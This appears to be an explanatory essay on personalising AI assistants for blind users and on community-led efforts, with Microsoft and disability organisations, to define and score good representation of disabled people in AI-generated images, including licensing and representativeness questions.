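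The locating task gives the sceptics more support. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right object 72.5% of the time with no example, presumably because there was often only one bottle in view, and did worse when shown a picture. So a general model may already be good enough for someone who lives alone and owns one guide cane. Stronger models have come out since this test and would probably do better at both tasks, but they would still need information about which object belongs to whom.

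On the 2023 podcast, Morrison replied that larger models will probably need more personalisation. She expects them to underlie many or perhaps all of our experiences with technology, so a poor fit would matter in more places. That's reasonable, but it concerns how widely people will use the models. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that a capable model can also make personalisation easier, since a single picture in the prompt was often enough.

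Models do not always use personal information well. In *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lhim and Park (2026) gave models pictures and written profiles of people and objects, then asked multiple-choice questions about new scenes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models, each scored 83.1%. Across the systems tested, difficulty recognising the right person or object still limited performance, and irrelevant personal details often led to wrong answers. *MMPB* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found that safety training tended to make commercial models avoid personalisation involving people. A blind user who wants to teach an assistant to recognise a friend could run into that restriction.

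### How much work teaching takes

Even a useful teaching feature will fail if it takes too much effort. In the 2023 evaluation, teaching an object took 2.4 minutes on average, falling to about one minute after a participant had taught three or four. All 15 participants agreed that they had quickly learned how to do it. But they taught 58 objects in total, rather than the 75 the instructions called for. The study doesn't establish whether they lost interest, ran out of time or had nothing else they wanted to find.

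Describing an object in words is often no easier than filming it. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked 11 blind people to customise Be My AI, first in a laboratory and then at home for ten days. Ten liked the idea of identifying their belongings by appearance, for example by asking for keys with a round green keychain. At home, they did this in only 6.6% of interactions. One woman wasn't sure what her keychain looked like. The researchers suggest letting people teach by example instead, which Be My AI didn't support. The app also didn't remember preferences between conversations.

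The same study shows why live guidance is still useful. One participant needed ten rounds of conversation to find the ranch dressing in her fridge. Be My AI also gave positions within the photograph, such as "top left of the image", but some people wanted directions relative to their hand. Find My Things avoids both problems. A general assistant could use its beeps and filming method without its small recognition model.

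More ambitious personalisation can take far more work. Morrison told Forward Future in 2025 that post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training, offers many new ways to create "bespoke experiences". *I, Robot?* describes how its lead author, who communicates through a speech device, tried something of this kind on himself. He spent seven months collecting 19,764 messages from his face-to-face conversations, removed those he didn't want to delegate to a model, and worked with a team to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini on the rest. The computing cost only about $120, but few people would keep records for that long to get a better speech device.

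Smart glasses could remove nearly all the effort of teaching a model. Xue and colleagues imagine glasses that watch the wearer's daily life and build a record of their friends, belongings and habits. That would be convenient for a blind person who finds filming difficult, but it would also bring back the kind of personalisation that Morrison objects to, in which a system infers what matters from behaviour. The wearer might not know what was in the record, and would need an accessible way to inspect it before correcting a mistake.

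## Communities that define and measure good representation

Morrison wants groups, not individuals, to decide what pictures such as "a blind person at work" should look like, because these pictures affect how strangers see a whole group. By contrast, one person can teach a phone what her keys look like because the result matters only to her. Developers already train image generators to avoid sexual and violent content, but Morrison told Microsoft that this isn't enough: "We also have to get to good." She argues that communities need to define "good" because developers can't achieve it until someone has described it.

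An image generator could leave out disabled people entirely without producing anything obviously offensive. Ottobock's *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026) reports that Sadeghiani found in 2025 that none of 444 generated images of people in 37 occupations showed anyone with a visible disability. If even one worker in fifty had a visible disability, a realistic set would include about nine such workers.

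In 2024, Mack and colleagues held focus groups on images generated from prompts that asked for a disabled person. As Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, the generators kept producing sad, lonely or incapable people and often made the equipment more prominent than its user. Microsoft's reviewers checked images from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability and found particularly high rates of defects for dwarfism and for blindness and low vision.

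### Building a community library

Thieme and Morrison's team therefore spent three months with three organisations. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa supports more than 3,000 learners in Kenya, the Short Stature Society of Kenya has over 600 members, and Little People of America (LPA) has over 7,500. Microsoft paid each organisation, and a lead from each worked on the project three days a week. Staff from all three co-wrote the paper.

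Their task was to describe their community's preferred representation, meaning the way it wishes to be portrayed in visual media. "There isn't a ground truth for how people should be represented," Thieme says in Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*. The team built software called the Community Library Creator to guide the leads through the work:

1. The lead picks about ten photographs that represent the community well and explains each choice. The researchers started with pictures because their colleagues, when asked about values, gave abstract answers that didn't specify what an image should contain.
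2. The lead arranges the main ideas as a magazine with a cover and five feature pages. This means choosing themes and thinking about how an outsider will see them.
3. The lead consults members and revises the themes.
4. The lead gathers about 400 photographs, ideally 20 for each of four sub-themes in five themes. For each photograph, the lead writes why it is a good representation and draws up to five labelled boxes around important people and objects.
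5. GPT-4o turns these explanations into prompts, image generators make pictures from the prompts, and the lead rates the pictures from 1 to 5.

Asking "why" brings out information that an ordinary caption would leave out. For example, one Kenyan photograph shows a blind shop owner and a sighted assistant stocking shelves. The lead explained that they arrange the products systematically so that the owner can remember where they are and manage with little help.

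All three organisations chose work as a theme, but they wanted it shown differently. LPA wanted people with dwarfism doing ordinary jobs. The Short Stature Society wanted leaders, such as a politician, along with bartenders and tea pickers. The Blind Trust's choices included a blind DJ.

Good representation could include unpleasant experiences. LPA's lead said she would still feel validated if some generated images showed people staring at a person with dwarfism, because that is part of her community's experience. She also recropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism to include the audience, who were members of the community too, because without them the picture could have suggested that the performers were being exploited.

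### The dispute over rural life

The Blind Trust held a workshop in Nairobi for 16 people with vision impairments, mostly young city-dwellers with formal jobs. Some of them objected to pictures of blind people in the countryside, which they feared would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving those pictures out could marginalise rural members, none of whom attended.

The lead didn't want to impose the workshop's idea of a positive image on people who might see themselves differently. He suggested consulting rural members and holding another workshop if the disagreement continued. When he later visited rural areas, he met many blind farmers. He told the researchers, "We assumed visually impaired people didn't farm," and added farming as a sub-theme.

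If he had stopped after the workshop, the library could have omitted these farmers and still counted as the community's own definition. The visits are good evidence for consulting widely instead of relying on a small panel, even a panel of disabled people. But the library ended up with only 13 photographs of farming, and it was the lead who decided to include the subject.

### Training a Community Scorer

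A lead can't check every picture a generator makes. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), Morrison and her colleagues try to automate the lead's judgement. A Community Scorer is a model fine-tuned on one community's ratings to predict how well a generated image matches the representation that community prefers.

The researchers ran 100 prompts from each library through three image generators of varying quality, producing about 300 pictures per community. After the lead rated these, the researchers used 70% of the ratings to fine-tune Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model that processes text and images, and the remaining 30% to select the best version. The finished scorer takes a picture and its prompt and outputs a number from 1 to 5.

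Each picture gets a single overall rating because the leads found it hard to separate or compare faults. They couldn't say consistently whether it was worse to draw a disabled adult like a child or to leave out the disability. One generated picture showed a person of short stature at a blackboard. The Short Stature Society's lead liked the demonstration, but thought the person looked like a child in uniform and that the stool was dangerous. The stools her community uses fold and have a second step, which a test that only checked for a stool would have missed.

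In another 2026 project, Johnson, Morrison and colleagues interviewed community members and wrote rubrics, or explicit marking criteria, for an AI judge to apply to pictures of cultural artefacts. A rubric makes it easier to see why a picture scored badly, whereas a Community Scorer gives only a number. But writing a rubric takes many rounds of revision and a lot of help from researchers, so it is difficult for many communities.

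The ratings also raise the question of whether a person in a picture has to "look" disabled. Leads gave low marks when they couldn't recognise the disability. A blind person often needs a cane, a guide dog or a braille device to be recognisable as blind in a photograph, yet the Blind Trust's lead disliked the stock image of a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a dog. Thieme and colleagues review studies of avatars that found disabled people differ in when they want to disclose a disability. A scorer that rewards visible signs of disability could give low marks to a realistic picture of a blind person in a meeting.

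### How well the scorers work

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the same leads rate 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. They measured agreement between scorer and lead with Kendall's τ, which compares the pictures two at a time. If the scorer and the lead put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in the opposite order, τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*), ignoring ties. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random ordering gives about 0.

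| Kendall's τ with the lead's ratings | Blind people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, which compares image and text | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| CAIRE, which measures cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore, which asks a model how well image and text match | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
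| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A τ of 0.50 means the scorer and the lead agree on the order of about 75% of pairs. At 0.22 they agree on about 61%, which isn't much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The Community Scorers beat the same model without fine-tuning, and the difference was statistically significant for all three communities. They also beat LLaVAScore, the best standard metric overall, in all three comparisons, but none of those differences was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The claim of "significantly better" in the paper's abstract is therefore too strong. The tests also don't include a leading 2026 model given the community's themes and a few rated examples, which might do as well without fine-tuning.

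Part of the difficulty is that people rate inconsistently. The Blind Trust's lead rated some pictures again six months later, and the agreement between his two sets of ratings was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. He had become stricter and noticed faults, such as a blindfold, that he had missed the first time. The scorer's agreement with him was 0.24.

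The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The filters kept 69–90% of the pictures that the leads considered good and 20–50% of those they considered bad. Phi-4 without fine-tuning kept nearly all the pictures.

Suppose a generator makes 60 good pictures and 40 bad ones, and the filter keeps 80% of the good and 35% of the bad. Users then see 48 good pictures and 14 bad ones, so the proportion of good pictures rises from 60% to 77%. The filter also discards 12 good pictures. If those tended to show unusual people or settings, the filter would share a fault with the CLIP-based filters that Morrison's team has criticised.

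This kind of filter can't replace an ordinary safety system. The researchers had removed most of the worst images before the leads saw them, so the scorers learned little about extreme failures. Their training images also came from three generators released in 2024 and 2025, and newer generators may make different mistakes.

### Who may use the photographs

A photo library that helps developers depict disabled people well could also help someone exploit them. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) cites the use of image generators to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. The libraries contain photographs of identifiable people, including children.

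Choksi and colleagues helped the three organisations write "modular" licences. Each lead began with a Creative Commons licence, a standard set of permissions for reusing a work, and then added clauses about credit, permitted and banned uses, and the community's values. All three chose a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the organisation and share adaptations on the same terms.

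The added clauses varied. The Kenyan blindness organisation banned changes to its photographs and opposed their circulation on social media, because people had turned pictures of disabled people into memes. The Kenyan short-stature organisation allowed many more uses, but banned surveillance and attempts to identify the people shown. The American dwarfism organisation ruled out use by pharmaceutical companies or for entertainment. It had long refused to let anyone use its materials to market treatments for dwarfism, because its members didn't want to be "altered".

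The American draft also banned use by for-profit organisations. Taken literally, this would exclude the companies that make the most popular image generators. For its published dataset, LPA names a different licence, a Creative Commons one that forbids sharing modified versions. LPA says in its description that this licence rules out pharmaceutical and entertainment uses. But the standard text allows commercial use and doesn't single out any industry, so a company could dispute the ban.

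Even a licence with no loopholes would be hard to enforce. One lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions", and whether Hugging Face, the site that hosts the libraries, would check that people followed them. Choksi and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, but they recommend that platforms log access and help communities document misuse. A log would show who had downloaded a photograph, but people usually can't tell from a generated picture which photographs trained the model. Microsoft says that communities can remove a person's data later on request, but this won't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

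### The Ottobock library

Ottobock, a German manufacturer of artificial limbs, used the Community Library Creator to make two more libraries, one for arms and one for legs, which it published in July 2026. They contain about 800 images in total, and more than 60 people contributed. One contributor, the Paralympic swimmer Andreas Onea, lost his left arm as a child. When he asked an image generator for an action figure of himself, it first refused and eventually gave him an extra half arm.

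People who want to download the images must register and agree to terms of use, according to Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing*. Registration at least gives the company a record of who has them.

The project shows that the method can work for another disability, but a manufacturer is an odd representative for a community. According to Ottobock (2026), the people who defined good representation were users of its prostheses. Some of the pictures came from the company's archives. People who have lost a limb and prefer not to wear a prosthesis may not be well represented in the result. Martin Böhm, an Ottobock executive, told Microsoft that the community retains editorial authority.

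### Who speaks for a community

The advocacy organisations are more natural representatives, but there too a single lead gave the ratings on behalf of hundreds or thousands of people. According to Choksi and colleagues, only two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented.

Morrison's team replies that the leads earned their authority through months of consultation. The Blind Trust's lead, for example, consulted more than 50 people on his field trips after the workshop. The researchers also distrust the usual alternative of paying anonymous strangers for ratings. Thieme and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues in which raters from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotyped pictures of it.

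This is a good reason to choose raters from the community, but it doesn't justify choosing only one. Every test of a Community Scorer compared it with the lead whose ratings had trained it, so a scorer could agree closely with the lead and still misjudge what most members want. Having another 20 members rate the same test pictures would be a fairly easy way to check this.

The consultations also had gaps. The Short Stature Society consulted 57 people but no elderly members. LPA consulted only board members and committee chairs, and nobody represented its LGBTQ members. Thieme and colleagues argue that no process is perfectly inclusive, and that communities, not developers, should decide whose voices count. However, the American lead told Choksi and colleagues that long-standing families have extra influence within the organisation and that places on an important committee depend on "who knows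 who".

Microsoft's influence is another concern, because it paid the organisations and built the software. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their structure steered the results, though communities could depart from it, as LPA did by using three themes instead of five. Microsoft's researchers also removed the most offensive pictures to spare the leads distress, which is reasonable, but it meant that researchers made some of the decisions about what was unacceptable.

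Paying the organisations seems right, especially given the complaint in *Cripping AI* about the work disabled people do to create access. The leads also valued the project. LPA's lead said other people usually make decisions for disabled people, and called the chance to have a say "life changing". But paid partners who are also co-authors are not independent judges of the process, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

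The communities' greatest weakness is that no company has to use what they produce. Thieme and colleagues leave the question of how the libraries can best improve a model to future work, and the scorer experiments filtered pictures without changing the generators. Microsoft's chief accessibility officer, Neil Barnett, said in Ottobock's announcement that the company was committed to authentic and respectful images of disabled people, but he didn't promise that a generator would have to reach a particular score before release. However, the researchers are publishing the leads' ratings, so outsiders could train their own scorers and report how each new generator, including Microsoft's, performs.
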